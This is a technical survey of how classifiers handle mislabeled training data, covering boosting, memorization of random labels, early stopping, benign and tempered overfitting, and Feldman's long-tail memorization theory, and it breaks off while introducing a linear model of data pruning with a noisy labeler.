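The simplest way to interpolate is to keep training. Each step of ordinary training slightly lowers the average loss on a batch of samples, and a large enough network eventually predicts every training label correctly. Boosting and maximal-loss training reach this point faster by concentrating on the samples the model still gets wrong.

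### How AdaBoost treats a wrong label

AdaBoost is a boosting method that trains a series of simple classifiers and combines their votes. With two classes, labels y and predictions h(x) are either +1 or −1, and all samples start with the same weight. In the form that Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) give in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, each round has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the weighted samples and add up the weights of those it gets wrong. This is the weighted error ε.
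2. Compute α = ½ ln(1/ε − 1), which is the weight of this classifier's vote in the final model.
3. Multiply each sample's weight by exp(−α y h(x)), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

If the weighted error is 10%, α is ½ ln 9, or about 1.1, and exp(α) is 3. Step 3 triples the weight of each misclassified sample and cuts the weight of every other sample to a third, so the weight of a misclassified sample relative to the others grows ninefold. The misclassified samples make up 10% of the total weight before this step and exactly half afterward.

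Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the first classifier predicts the true class of every sample. It contradicts only the 100 wrong labels, so AdaBoost then gives those samples half of the total weight. If the second round produced the same classifier, its weighted error would be 50% and its vote would have zero weight. AdaBoost can therefore make progress only by adding a classifier that predicts something other than the true class for some samples.

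A single mislabeled sample can come to dominate in the same way. Its weight starts at 0.001 and grows fivefold after rescaling each time a classifier with 10% weighted error misclassifies it, to 0.005, 0.025 and then 0.125. After three rounds it counts as much as 125 average samples, and 729 times as much as a sample that all three classifiers got right. The next classifier can't reach a weighted error of 10% without fitting the wrong label. A correctly labeled but unusual sample gains weight just as fast when misclassified, because the formula does not depend on whether the label is true.

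*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) calls AdaBoost's sensitivity to random label noise well documented. AdaBoost in effect minimizes a convex penalty, which rises at least as steeply the further a prediction is on the wrong side of the boundary. Long and Servedio proved in 2010, and *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates, that for every such penalty and every rate of random noise below one half, there is a task on which minimizing the penalty gives a classifier no better than guessing. This is a worst case, and AdaBoost often works well on real data with few wrong labels. The 2014 paper tests a boosting method with a non-convex penalty, one of several kinds of loss that limit the influence of a sample the classifier keeps getting wrong.

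### Minimizing the largest loss

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over m samples, (1/m) Σᵢ ℓᵢ, while maximal-loss training minimizes the largest single loss, maxᵢ ℓᵢ. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a model that gets one of 10,000 samples wrong has an average loss of 0.0001 but a maximal loss of 1. The maximal loss falls below 1 only if the model fits every label.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler use face detection to argue for fitting every training sample. A model can learn from typical photographs that faces are oval and have something like eyes, but only a few unusual photographs, such as one of a watermelon with eye-like marks, show that these features aren't enough to identify a face. If such cases make up 0.1% of the data, a model with an average error of 0.1% may get all of them wrong.

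Their algorithm draws half of its training samples uniformly and half according to weights that grow when the model gets a sample wrong. This avoids the slow final stage of ordinary training. At a training error of 0.13%, only about one in 12 random batches of 64 contains a misclassified sample, whereas their algorithm aims for about 32 useful samples in every batch. In their experiment, the algorithm reached zero training error after 30 epochs, while ordinary training still had an error of 0.13% after 14,000 epochs. Test error was 0.14% for their algorithm and 0.35% for ordinary training.

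However, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler had first trained a network in the ordinary way and kept only the samples it classified correctly. This removed about 4,000 of 32,000 faces and 4,000 of 250,000 other image sections. They took both the training set and the test set from the remaining samples. The experiment therefore shows that maximal-loss training works well after removing the samples that a trained network had misclassified. Those samples probably included most of the wrong labels and many of the unusual faces.

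They acknowledge that a single outlier, such as a wrong label, can make the result meaningless, and they adapt two known remedies. The first is to train on a random subset small enough that it probably contains no outliers. In their example, this works with at least 97% probability if the rare samples outnumber the outliers by about 4,600 to 1, which will be true of few real datasets. The second is to let the algorithm ignore up to K samples of its choice. This amounts to filtering, so the developer again has to decide how many labels to distrust.

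### Networks can fit random labels

Large neural networks can reach zero training error without any special method. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million adjustable weights fitted all 50,000 of them. Its accuracy on test images was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, the network also fitted every training label, but its test accuracy was 85.8%. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

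Random labels increased the training time only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network again fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of randomized labels. Zero training error is therefore not evidence that the labels are correct.

These results surprised researchers because they had usually explained a model's good predictions by saying that it could represent only fairly simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that such a model would have had a high training error on random labels. The networks had almost none, so something else must explain their accuracy on real data.

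### Clean patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that the order in which networks learn is part of the explanation. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the network classified many samples correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, all samples were about equally hard. They concluded that networks first learn patterns that many real samples share.

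They then randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on validation data peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

*Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains this order by how training updates add up. Suppose a training set contains 100 similar photographs of harmless moles, ten of them mislabeled "melanoma". With the usual logarithmic loss, each sample pushes the network's output toward its label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. If p starts at 0.5 for every sample, the correct labels push with a total strength of 90 × 0.5 = 45 and the wrong ones with 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the network soon predicts "harmless" for all 100.

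When the network gives "harmless" a probability of 0.9, the 90 correct labels push that probability up with a strength of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the 10 wrong labels push it down with a strength of 10 × 0.9 = 9, so they cancel out. Features that all the photographs share can't lower the loss any further. The network can then lower it only by memorizing the ten mislabeled photographs from details that set them apart, such as a hair or a reflection.

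### Early stopping

Early stopping takes advantage of this order. After each epoch, the developer measures accuracy on validation data and saves the model. Once accuracy has stopped improving for a while, the developer ends training and keeps the version with the highest accuracy. In the mole example, that version would ideally predict "harmless" for all 100 photographs.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, can make it easier to stop training at the right time. Arpit and colleagues found that it slowed the memorization of random labels with little effect on accuracy on real data. But it doesn't prevent memorization. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network fitted about 90% of the random labels even with dropout and similar measures.

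According to *Memorization in deep learning*, networks learn both unusual samples and wrong labels late, because few other samples push the weights in the same direction. Stopping training early enough to avoid memorizing the ten wrong labels may therefore also prevent the network from learning a rare kind of melanoma.

Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023), in *United We Stand*, likewise argue that networks can still learn useful features while their overall accuracy is falling. They train several networks to the end and predict the class with the most votes across all networks and epochs. On image and text data with label noise, this voting prevented most of the loss of accuracy in late training and was often more accurate than stopping at the best epoch. Voting works because wrong predictions caused by memorized noise tend to appear late and differ between networks. Stern and colleagues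 also prove that, under some assumptions, linear regression models disagree more on new inputs when they begin to overfit.

### A wrong label can be harmless after the model has fitted it

The nearest-neighbor classifier shows how much harm interpolation can do. It predicts the label of the most similar training sample, so it reproduces every training label. Suppose the input fully determines the class, 10% of the training labels are flipped at random, and the data are so dense that a new input's nearest training sample always has the same true class. That sample's label is wrong 10% of the time, so the classifier gets 10% of true classes wrong. The Bayes classifier, which always predicts the more likely class, gets none wrong. More data won't help the nearest-neighbor classifier, because 10% of the labels will still be flipped.

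If the test labels have the same noise, the nearest-neighbor classifier's predictions differ from 18% of them and the Bayes classifier's from 10%. This fits a classic result by Cover and Hart that, with enough data, the nearest-neighbor error is at most twice the Bayes error. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) cite this result in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*.

A small change to the classifier removes nearly all of the harm. The classifier still returns a training sample's label when an input is identical to that sample, but for any other input it takes a majority vote among the 11 nearest samples. This version also fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but it misclassifies a new input only if at least six of the 11 labels are wrong. With 10% random noise, that happens for about 0.03% of new inputs.

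### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to their error as the training set grows without limit and the noise rate stays the same:

- Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the Bayes error.
- It is tempered if the error settles above the Bayes error but below that of random guessing, which is 1 − 1/K for K equally common classes.
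- It is catastrophic if the error approaches that of random guessing.

The nearest-neighbor classifier is tempered. Barzilai and colleagues show that a single method can be any of these kinds, depending on one setting, β. In their method, every training label votes on the class of a new input with weight 1/r^β, where r is the distance from the input to that training sample. For any positive β, the weight grows without bound as r approaches zero, so the method fits every training label.

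If β equals the input dimension d, overfitting is benign. If β is larger than d, the closest labels dominate, so a wrong label affects the area around it and the overfitting is tempered. If β is smaller than d, distant labels have too much influence. On some tasks the error then stays above a fixed level no matter how few labels are wrong, which Barzilai and colleagues define as catastrophic overfitting.

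Mallinar and colleagues found that neural networks trained to zero error are usually tempered. They flipped different shares of the labels in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Test error on true labels rose with the share of flipped labels and persisted as they added training data. Across their classification experiments, each percentage point of flipped labels eventually raised the error by about one point, as it does for the nearest-neighbor classifier. When they instead stopped training at the best moment, on images of the digits 0 and 1, the error approached zero as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels. All of these datasets were of moderate size and had artificial, random noise.

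A theoretical result suggests that an interpolating network can still predict well despite wrong labels, even if its training does not favor simple solutions. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a network chosen at random from all those that fit every training label. If a smaller network could represent the true rule and a share of the labels is corrupted, the error has an upper limit roughly proportional to that share. But the limit is also proportional to the network's width, so it is too high to be useful for wide networks unless very few labels are wrong.

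### What a model stores and what it expresses

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, gives a way to measure the difference between harmful and harmless interpolation. The paper distinguishes storage, the information about the training labels that the trained model retains, from expression, the information about the training sample that reaches predictions for new inputs.

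All interpolating methods store the same amount of label noise. A model that fits n labels stores exactly n · H(Y|X) bits of it, where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about a label given its input, because anyone with the model and the training inputs could recover every label. The amount of noise stored therefore can't explain why some interpolating methods predict better than others.

Nikolaou defines expressed information as the entropy of the predictions a method would make for one new input if it were trained many times, each time on a new sample from the same source. Entropy is the same measure of spread used for split votes. With two classes, the expressed information is 0.47 bits if one model in ten predicts a different class from the rest.

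The paper illustrates this with an artificial task. Each input has one informative feature, a number from 0 to 7, and 16 random bits unrelated to the class. The class is 1 if the number is at least 4. The label is then flipped with 20% probability if the number is even and 10% if it is odd, so the Bayes error is 15%. With 4,096 training samples, each interpolating method stores about 2,437 bits of noise.

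Five methods fit all the training labels except for about 0.1% that contradict each other on identical inputs. Memorize-and-smooth returns the stored label if the input is in the training set, and otherwise returns the most common label among training samples with the same informative feature. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees trained on random variations of the data, while gradient boosting adds up many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The last two columns of the table come from a separate run with ten models per method.

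| Method | Excess risk | Expressed information (bits) | Disagreement between models trained on separate samples | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.2% | 15.0% |
| Random forest | 0.005 | 0.045 | 1.4% | 15.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.064 | 0.406 | 17.0% | 21.3% |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.125 | 0.642 | 29.5% | 27.3% |
| Single decision tree, full depth | 0.131 | 0.660 | 30.6% | 28.0% |

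Excess risk differs by a factor of more than 100 between methods that have memorized the same noise. Nikolaou designed memorize-and-smooth for this task, knowing in advance which feature matters, so a developer can't expect to match it. The random forest comes close without that knowledge. Each of its trees memorizes labels, but a wrong label rarely affects enough trees to change the vote on a new input. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) had already attributed the success of both AdaBoost and random forests to this kind of averaging.

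Averaging worked less well for boosting in this example. In another run on the same task, gradient boosting reached its lowest excess risk, 0.011, after 15 rounds. By round 200, excess risk had risen to 0.050, and expressed information had risen from 0.09 to 0.35 bits. On a real medical dataset with 20% of the training labels flipped, test error rose from a low of 10.1% to 14.4% by the end of training.

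### Why disagreement tracks excess risk

With two classes, excess risk depends on how often retrained models predict the less likely class. If q(x) is the probability of class 1 for input x and w(x) is the share of retrained models that predict the less likely class there, then

excess risk = average over inputs of |2q(x) − 1| · w(x).

If the labels for an input are split 80–20 and a fifth of the models predict the less likely class, so that w(x) = 0.2, the input contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to the excess risk. Two separately trained models disagree on it with probability 2w(x)(1 − w(x)), or 32%. As long as w(x) is below one half, excess risk and disagreement both increase with w(x).

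Nikolaou uses this to bound the excess risk of methods whose most common prediction is always the more likely class. Their excess risk is at most the disagreement rate and at least that rate times the smallest distance between q(x) and one half. In the artificial task this distance is 0.3, so a disagreement rate of 29.5% means an excess risk between 0.089 and 0.295. The nearest-neighbor classifier had a measured excess risk of 0.124.

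Disagreement does not track total error in the same way. The random forest's models disagree on 1.4% of inputs, but their test error is 15.4%, nearly all of which is Bayes error. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* found that the two rates are about equal for image networks. According to Nikolaou, this happens when a method's predictions vary as much as newly drawn labels would, as they do for the nearest-neighbor classifier.

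The models must also train on separate samples, because two nearest-neighbor classifiers with the same training data never disagree, however many of the labels are wrong. In five-fold cross-validation, each wrong label is in four of the five training sets, which hides much of the disagreement it would otherwise cause. The search for disputed samples can also miss a sample next to a wrong label, because different kinds of models trained on the same folds may all misclassify it.

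A developer can measure disagreement by splitting the training data in half, training the same method on each half, and comparing the two classifiers' predictions on unlabeled inputs. Nikolaou used this measure to choose among six methods designed to fit every label, on 15 real datasets with three kinds of artificial noise. The chosen method's test error was on average 0.55 percentage points above the best candidate's, compared with 1.36 points when choosing by accuracy on noisy validation labels. Five-fold cross-validation did about as well as the disagreement measure (0.56 points) but took four times as much computation.

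### When low disagreement is misleading

The disagreement formula gives the same result for w(x) = 0 and w(x) = 1. Models that all predict the less likely class never disagree, although their excess risk is as high as possible. Nikolaou describes two situations in which this happens.

Low disagreement can result from underfitting, because a model that is too simple for the task makes the same mistakes whatever sample it trains on. When the list of candidates grew from six to 19 methods, including simple ones, choosing by disagreement led to test errors 7.5 points above the best candidate's on average, compared with 2.0 points for five-fold cross-validation. Low disagreement is therefore a good sign only for models that are flexible enough for the task.

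The other is asymmetric noise, in which labels of one class are wrong more often than those of the other. Suppose 30% of melanomas are recorded as harmless but no harmless moles are recorded as melanoma. If 60% of lesions of a certain kind are melanomas, only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of lesions of that kind will be labeled "melanoma". Models that learn from these labels will agree on "harmless" whenever the true probability of melanoma is below 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. Validation labels with the same errors don't reveal the problem.

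The evidence for the disagreement rule comes from small networks and datasets of at most about 2,000 samples. Nikolaou notes that nobody has tested whether the rule works for large networks or for real labeling errors such as those in CIFAR-10N.

### When forcing a fit amounts to learning noise

If wrong labels are scattered at random, fitting every sample mainly harms methods in which a single label can decide the predictions for nearby inputs. These include nearest-neighbor classifiers, single deep trees, boosting over many rounds and, in most experiments, networks trained to zero error. A random forest can fit the same labels with little loss of accuracy. This may also explain why voting among models trained on all the data often did better than filtering in the experiments described earlier.

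If wrong labels cluster, averaging doesn't solve the problem. Where 60% of labels are wrong, a nearest-neighbor classifier gets 60% of new inputs wrong, and a vote among the 11 nearest samples gets 75% wrong. Early stopping doesn't help there either, because a consistent labeling mistake is a pattern that many samples share, and the network learns such patterns early.

Fitting ambiguous samples exactly can amount to learning noise even if every label is correct. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain kind of scan are ill. A model that fits each of these outcomes and copies them to similar scans will predict "ill" for about 30% of new patients, although "healthy" is the better prediction for all of them. Each "ill" prediction has a 70% chance of being wrong, compared with 30% for "healthy", so the excess risk on such scans is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percentage points.

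Fitting a rare, correctly labeled sample is not learning noise, but it helps the model only if the label also affects predictions for similar inputs. If ten harmless moles surround one unusual melanoma in the training data, a vote among the 11 nearest samples will classify the next such melanoma as harmless. A classifier that copies the label of the single nearest sample may get it right, but it would also copy that label if it were wrong.

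## Rare but correct samples as a reason to keep disputed data

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that fitting rare, correctly labeled samples improves accuracy by several percentage points in many datasets, and that a model can't get this benefit without also memorizing some useless or wrong labels.

The argument treats each class as a mixture of many small groups, or subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, divide into species, and each species into close-ups, birds in foliage and birds in the sky. The distribution of these groups is long-tailed, meaning that a few are common but the many uncommon ones together make up a large part of the data. Many of the uncommon groups will appear exactly once in the training set.

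Suppose a training set contains one photograph of a pink melanoma and no other pink lesions. If pink melanomas make up about 1/n of all lesions, a model that learns from this photograph will classify about one more lesion correctly for every n new lesions. If the case will never recur, learning from it gains nothing. The training set is the same in both cases, so it provides no way to distinguish them.

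This example adapts one of Feldman's. Half of all inputs come from 500 recurring groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half come from 500,000 outlier groups, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. In a training set of 1,000 samples, on average about 184 recurring groups and 500 outlier groups appear exactly once. A model that memorizes all 684 of these samples will correctly classify future inputs from the 184 recurring groups, which make up 18.4% of all inputs. If it instead guesses between two classes on those inputs, its error rises by 9.2 percentage points. Dropping only the 500 outlier samples would barely raise the error, but nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 184.

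### Memorization and out-of-fold votes

Feldman defines how strongly a training method A memorizes the label of sample i in a training set S as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when h trains on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when h trains on S without sample i],

where h is the trained model and the probabilities cover the random choices in training. If a method predicts the recorded label in 98% of runs with the sample and 30% of runs without it, the memorization score is 0.68. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized if the score exceeds some constant, such as 0.5.

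The consensus score uses out-of-fold predictions to estimate the probability that a model trained without a sample predicts its label. If the final model fits every label, the sample's memorization score is therefore about one minus its consensus score. A model must memorize a disputed sample to some extent to fit it, and a filter that removes samples whose labels most models contradict removes those that need the most memorization.

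### The cost of not fitting single samples

Feldman's theorem gives the price of leaving single samples unfitted when all labels are correct:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of single samples the model gets wrong).

The lowest achievable error here is the best that any method could do with the same amount of training data, so it is usually higher than the Bayes error. The cost term is

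τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group and E is the average over groups. The probability that a group appears exactly once among n samples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the frequency one should expect of a group after seeing it exactly once. In the example above, it is about 0.27 in 1,000, because 27% of the single samples come from groups with a frequency of 1 in 1,000.

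For a more realistic case, Feldman uses a Zipf distribution, in which the kth most common group is 1/k as frequent as the most common one. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only ones from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A model that guesses among ten equally common classes on groups with only one sample has an error about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9) above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

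The harm from ignoring single samples depends on how many groups have a frequency near 1/n. If every group is much more common or much rarer than that, τ₁ is tiny and there is almost no harm. Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, find a similar pattern for data made up of bell-shaped clusters. A linear classifier cannot get its error below a certain level, while a nonlinear classifier able to memorize can, and the gap between the two narrows as the tail gets shorter.

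### Deciding on an isolated sample

Suppose there are two classes, the label of a single sample is wrong with probability ν, and nothing else is known about the sample's group. A model that follows the label misclassifies the group's future members with probability ν, while one that predicts the other class misclassifies them with probability 1 − ν. Following the label is therefore the better choice whenever ν is below one half. Its expected advantage is (1 − 2ν)τ₁, which is 0.8τ₁ at 10% noise and 0.2τ₁ at 40%.

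In Feldman's theorem for noisy labels, the error added by not fitting a sample that is the only one from its subpopulation is multiplied by a margin, the probability that the recorded class is right minus the probability of the most likely other class. With more than two classes, a label can therefore be worth fitting even if it is usually wrong. If 80% of labels in a ten-class dataset are replaced at random from all ten classes, a recorded label is right 28% of the time, but each other class is right 8% of the time.

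Developers usually know something about the group, because models trained on the other samples make a prediction for it. Let q be the probability of the recorded class according to those models, before taking the label itself into account. If the noise is random, the label is right with probability

q(1 − ν) / [q(1 − ν) + (1 − q)ν],

which is above one half exactly when q is greater than ν. At 10% noise, the label is right with probability 90% if q is 0.5, 69% if q is 0.2 and 32% if q is 0.05. An evenly split vote is thus no reason to reject a label unless labels for such samples are wrong more than half the time, while confident agreement on the other class can be.

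However, this calculation requires calibrated probabilities, and models are often poorly calibrated on rare samples. Models trained without any pink melanomas may assign one a high probability of being harmless only because most lesions are harmless.

### When a wrong label spreads to other groups

In the argument so far, a wrong label causes errors only in the sample's own group. To extend the theorem to images and text, Feldman assumes that groups do not overlap, that all members of a group have the same class, and that a model's prediction for a single training sample largely carries over to the rest of its group. A nearest-neighbor classifier fully meets the last condition if every member of a group is closer to the other members than to anything outside it.

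Real models can also spread a label beyond the group. Suppose a right label does no harm elsewhere, but a wrong one reverses correct predictions in neighboring groups that make up a share m of future inputs. The expected advantage of following the label is then

(1 − 2ν)τ₁ − νm.

The advantage is positive only if m is less than 8τ₁ at 10% noise, or less than about 1.3τ₁ at 30% noise. With the Zipf value of τ₁, 8τ₁ is about 3.8/n. A group with 20 training samples makes up roughly 20/n of future inputs, so a wrong label that reversed the predictions for a fifth of the group, about 4/n, would cancel the advantage at 10% noise. Whether a wrong label spreads that far depends on the training method, as does the harm from interpolation in general.

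Learning a correctly labeled sample can also harm predictions on other samples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which memorizing some atypical samples made networks worse at classifying typical ones. Those networks were trained to resist deliberately manipulated inputs, so the effect may differ in ordinary training.

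### What happens without the memorized images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Leaving out one sample at a time and retraining would have taken millions of runs, so they instead trained each model on a random 70% of the training set. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other datasets.

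About 1,400 of the ImageNet models were trained on any given image, and about 600 were not. The image's estimated memorization score is how much more often the first group predicts its recorded label than the second, with a standard error of at most about 2.4 percentage points. Feldman and Zhang estimated a training image's influence on a test image in the same way, by comparing how often models trained with and without the training image classify the test image correctly.

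About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. Feldman and Zhang looked through high-scoring images and found a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled ones. Losing the atypical images evidently hurt accuracy more than removing wrong labels helped. Some of the measured drop may not be a loss of true accuracy, though, because a model that has learned the labelers' systematic mistakes will match the same mistakes in the test set.

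Feldman and Zhang then paired training images with test images from the same class. They counted a pair if the model memorized the training image (a score of at least 0.25) and this raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these depended on a single training image.

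Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. This fits the theory well, since each memorized image mainly helped the model classify the few test images that resembled it.

The loss is probably larger than a developer should expect on new data, for two reasons. First, almost all pairs with an influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which are especially common in CIFAR-100, though more than 80% of pairs had a lower influence. Second, the experiment removed training images because they had a match in this particular test set, and fewer of them would have a match in another one.

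Feldman and Zhang tried a faster way to estimate memorization: they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This cut training time by a factor of 720 but found only 38 images with a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already memorized the labels, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training made little difference. A developer who uses this shortcut to look for disputed samples will miss most of them.

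### Film reviews and other text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks. They used a single trained model to estimate a sample's memorization as the amount the probability of its label would fall if the sample counted slightly less in training. On a set of 6,920 sentences from film reviews, removing the 30% most memorized sentences lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. Removing memorized samples also lowered accuracy more than random removal on the other two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and sorting questions by topic.

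The most memorized reviews were unusual for their class. In the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% in all negative reviews and 15% in the least memorized tenth. One of these highly memorized reviews called a film a "monumental achievement" in inept filmmaking. But a high memorization score can also come from an ambiguous sample. One of the most memorized positive reviews praised the director and then complained that the story offered little more than flashing lights and a rattling noise, and careful readers might well disagree about its label.

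### Combining features that appeared only once

In Feldman's model, a single sample helps only with inputs from its own group. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that it can also help with new combinations. Suppose a model predicts a number by adding up the contributions of an input's features, and has already learned that a common feature contributes 2. One training sample with this feature and rare feature A has a target of 5, so A contributes 3. Another with the common feature and rare feature B has a target of 6, so B contributes 4. The model can now predict 7 for an input with only A and B, although no training sample contained both.

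Zhou and colleagues prove that linear models can do this for nearly all features in the training data, including many that appear only once, provided that few samples contain several rare features. If the targets contain small random errors, each feature that appeared only once adds an error of about the same size to a prediction. A grossly wrong target does more damage. If the target for A had been recorded as 9 instead of 5, every prediction involving A would be off by 4.

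The experiments cover simulated linear data and small image networks. In one, a network saw three images and had to predict the sum of their values. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each assigned a value from 0 to 9 and shown once in training. The test inputs contained two of these ten images, in combinations not seen in training. The table compares the test loss with and without strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that here kept the networks from fully memorizing the training data.

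| How the network combines the three images | Test loss, memorizing | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up one output per image | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on the features of each image | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on the features of each image | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes the three images together from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorization helped the networks that processed each image separately, but the one that mixed the images from the start did badly with or without it. The test used the same rare images as training, so the experiment tests whether networks can recombine memorized images, not whether they recognize new drawings of the same characters. All the labels were correct, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memorization can hurt when rare features are mislabeled.

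### Rare samples and wrong labels can look the same

Votes and scores can't reliably tell rare, correctly labeled samples from isolated, mislabeled ones. Under Feldman's theory, it is therefore better to fit both, provided enough of the labels are correct that fitting them helps more than fitting the wrong ones hurts. Li, Luo and colleagues list a low noise rate among the theory's assumptions and criticize current work for treating atypical samples and noise as the same thing.

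Whether a model should follow the labels of rare samples depends on the noise rate among those samples, which can be far higher than the overall rate. Suppose 1,700 of 10,000 samples are each the only one from its group, and half of all wrong labels fall on them. If 5% of all labels are wrong, 250 of the 1,700 (15%) are wrong, and the model should clearly follow the labels of these samples. If 20% of all labels are wrong, 1,000 of the 1,700 (59%) are wrong, and with two classes the model would do better to ignore them.

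Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that memorization can help or hurt depending on the data. They gave each training image an extra random label and penalized the network if an added output layer could predict that label from the network's internal features, which is possible only if those features identify individual images. The penalty substantially improved accuracy on ImageNet with some labels corrupted, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. On a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few images, the penalized network could no longer recognize those classes.

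On the ordinary ImageNet data, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%. This is consistent with the accuracy loss that Feldman and Zhang measured after removing memorized images, because a network can still learn what an image has in common with others without memorizing it. The penalty also moved some of the memorization from the last layer to earlier ones, and applying it to every layer did not improve accuracy.

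Additional training data can help tell rare samples from mislabeled ones. George and colleagues suggest data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training samples, such as cropped or mirrored photographs. Trust scores should then rise for samples that were difficult only because the model had seen too few like them, and stay low for samples whose labels cannot be predicted from the input. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) reports that how quickly a network learned samples under augmentation helped to separate atypical samples from noisy ones. Augmentation targeted at particular samples worked better than standard augmentation.

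This probably works best when a mislabeled sample resembles correctly labeled ones, because their copies contradict the wrong label. If the mislabeled sample is isolated, its copies all carry the wrong label and nothing contradicts them.

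## How the amount of data and the quality of labels change the choice

The case for keeping rare or disputed samples depends on how many of their labels are right and how much other data there is. Since 2022, several researchers have worked out both effects exactly for linear classifiers. In their theories, a sample is hard if it is close to the boundary between the classes and easy if it is far away. Models tend to disagree near the boundary, so rules about hard samples roughly apply to disputed ones too.

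### Hard samples when data are plentiful, easy ones when they are scarce

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studies data pruning, which aims to train models on less data without losing accuracy. It analyzes a linear classifier that learns from correctly labeled samples. To choose those samples, a second linear classifier, the probe, first trains briefly on all the data. Each sample gets a margin, m = y(w · x), where y is the label (+1 or −1), x is the input and w holds the probe's weights. The margin is large if the probe's prediction is correct with high confidence, near zero if the sample is close to the probe's boundary, and negative if the prediction differs from the label. The final classifier trains only on the samples with the smallest margins.

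When there were few samples for each input dimension, keeping the hardest samples worked worse than keeping a random selection of the same size, and keeping the easiest worked better. When there were many, keeping the hardest was clearly better than random selection. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy samples show roughly where the classes divide, which a model must learn first. With plenty of data, the model learns this anyway, and only hard samples can refine the boundary. An image network trained on parts of CIFAR-10 showed the same switch.

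The probe's errors limit how much data one can remove, because the samples closest to its boundary may be far from the true boundary, and their labels then give less information about where the true boundary is. If the angle between the two boundaries is θ, the probe misclassifies a share θ/180° of inputs. At 10°, or 5.6% error, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset no longer helps. At 20°, or 11% error, the limit is 46%.

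Using the best scores, Sorscher and colleagues could drop about 20% of the images in ImageNet with little loss of accuracy, but most scores did worse. All the scores also worsened the imbalance between classes, so they had to limit how much each class could shrink.

### When the labeler makes mistakes

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extend this theory to wrong labels. Their model has three linear classifiers:

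- The true classifier, with weights w\*, gives every input its correct class.
- The labeler, with weights w_g, produces the recorded labels. Its quality ρ is the cosine of the angle between w_g and w\*.
- The selector, with weights w_o, decides which samples to keep. Its quality ρ\* is the cosine of the angle between w_o and w\*.

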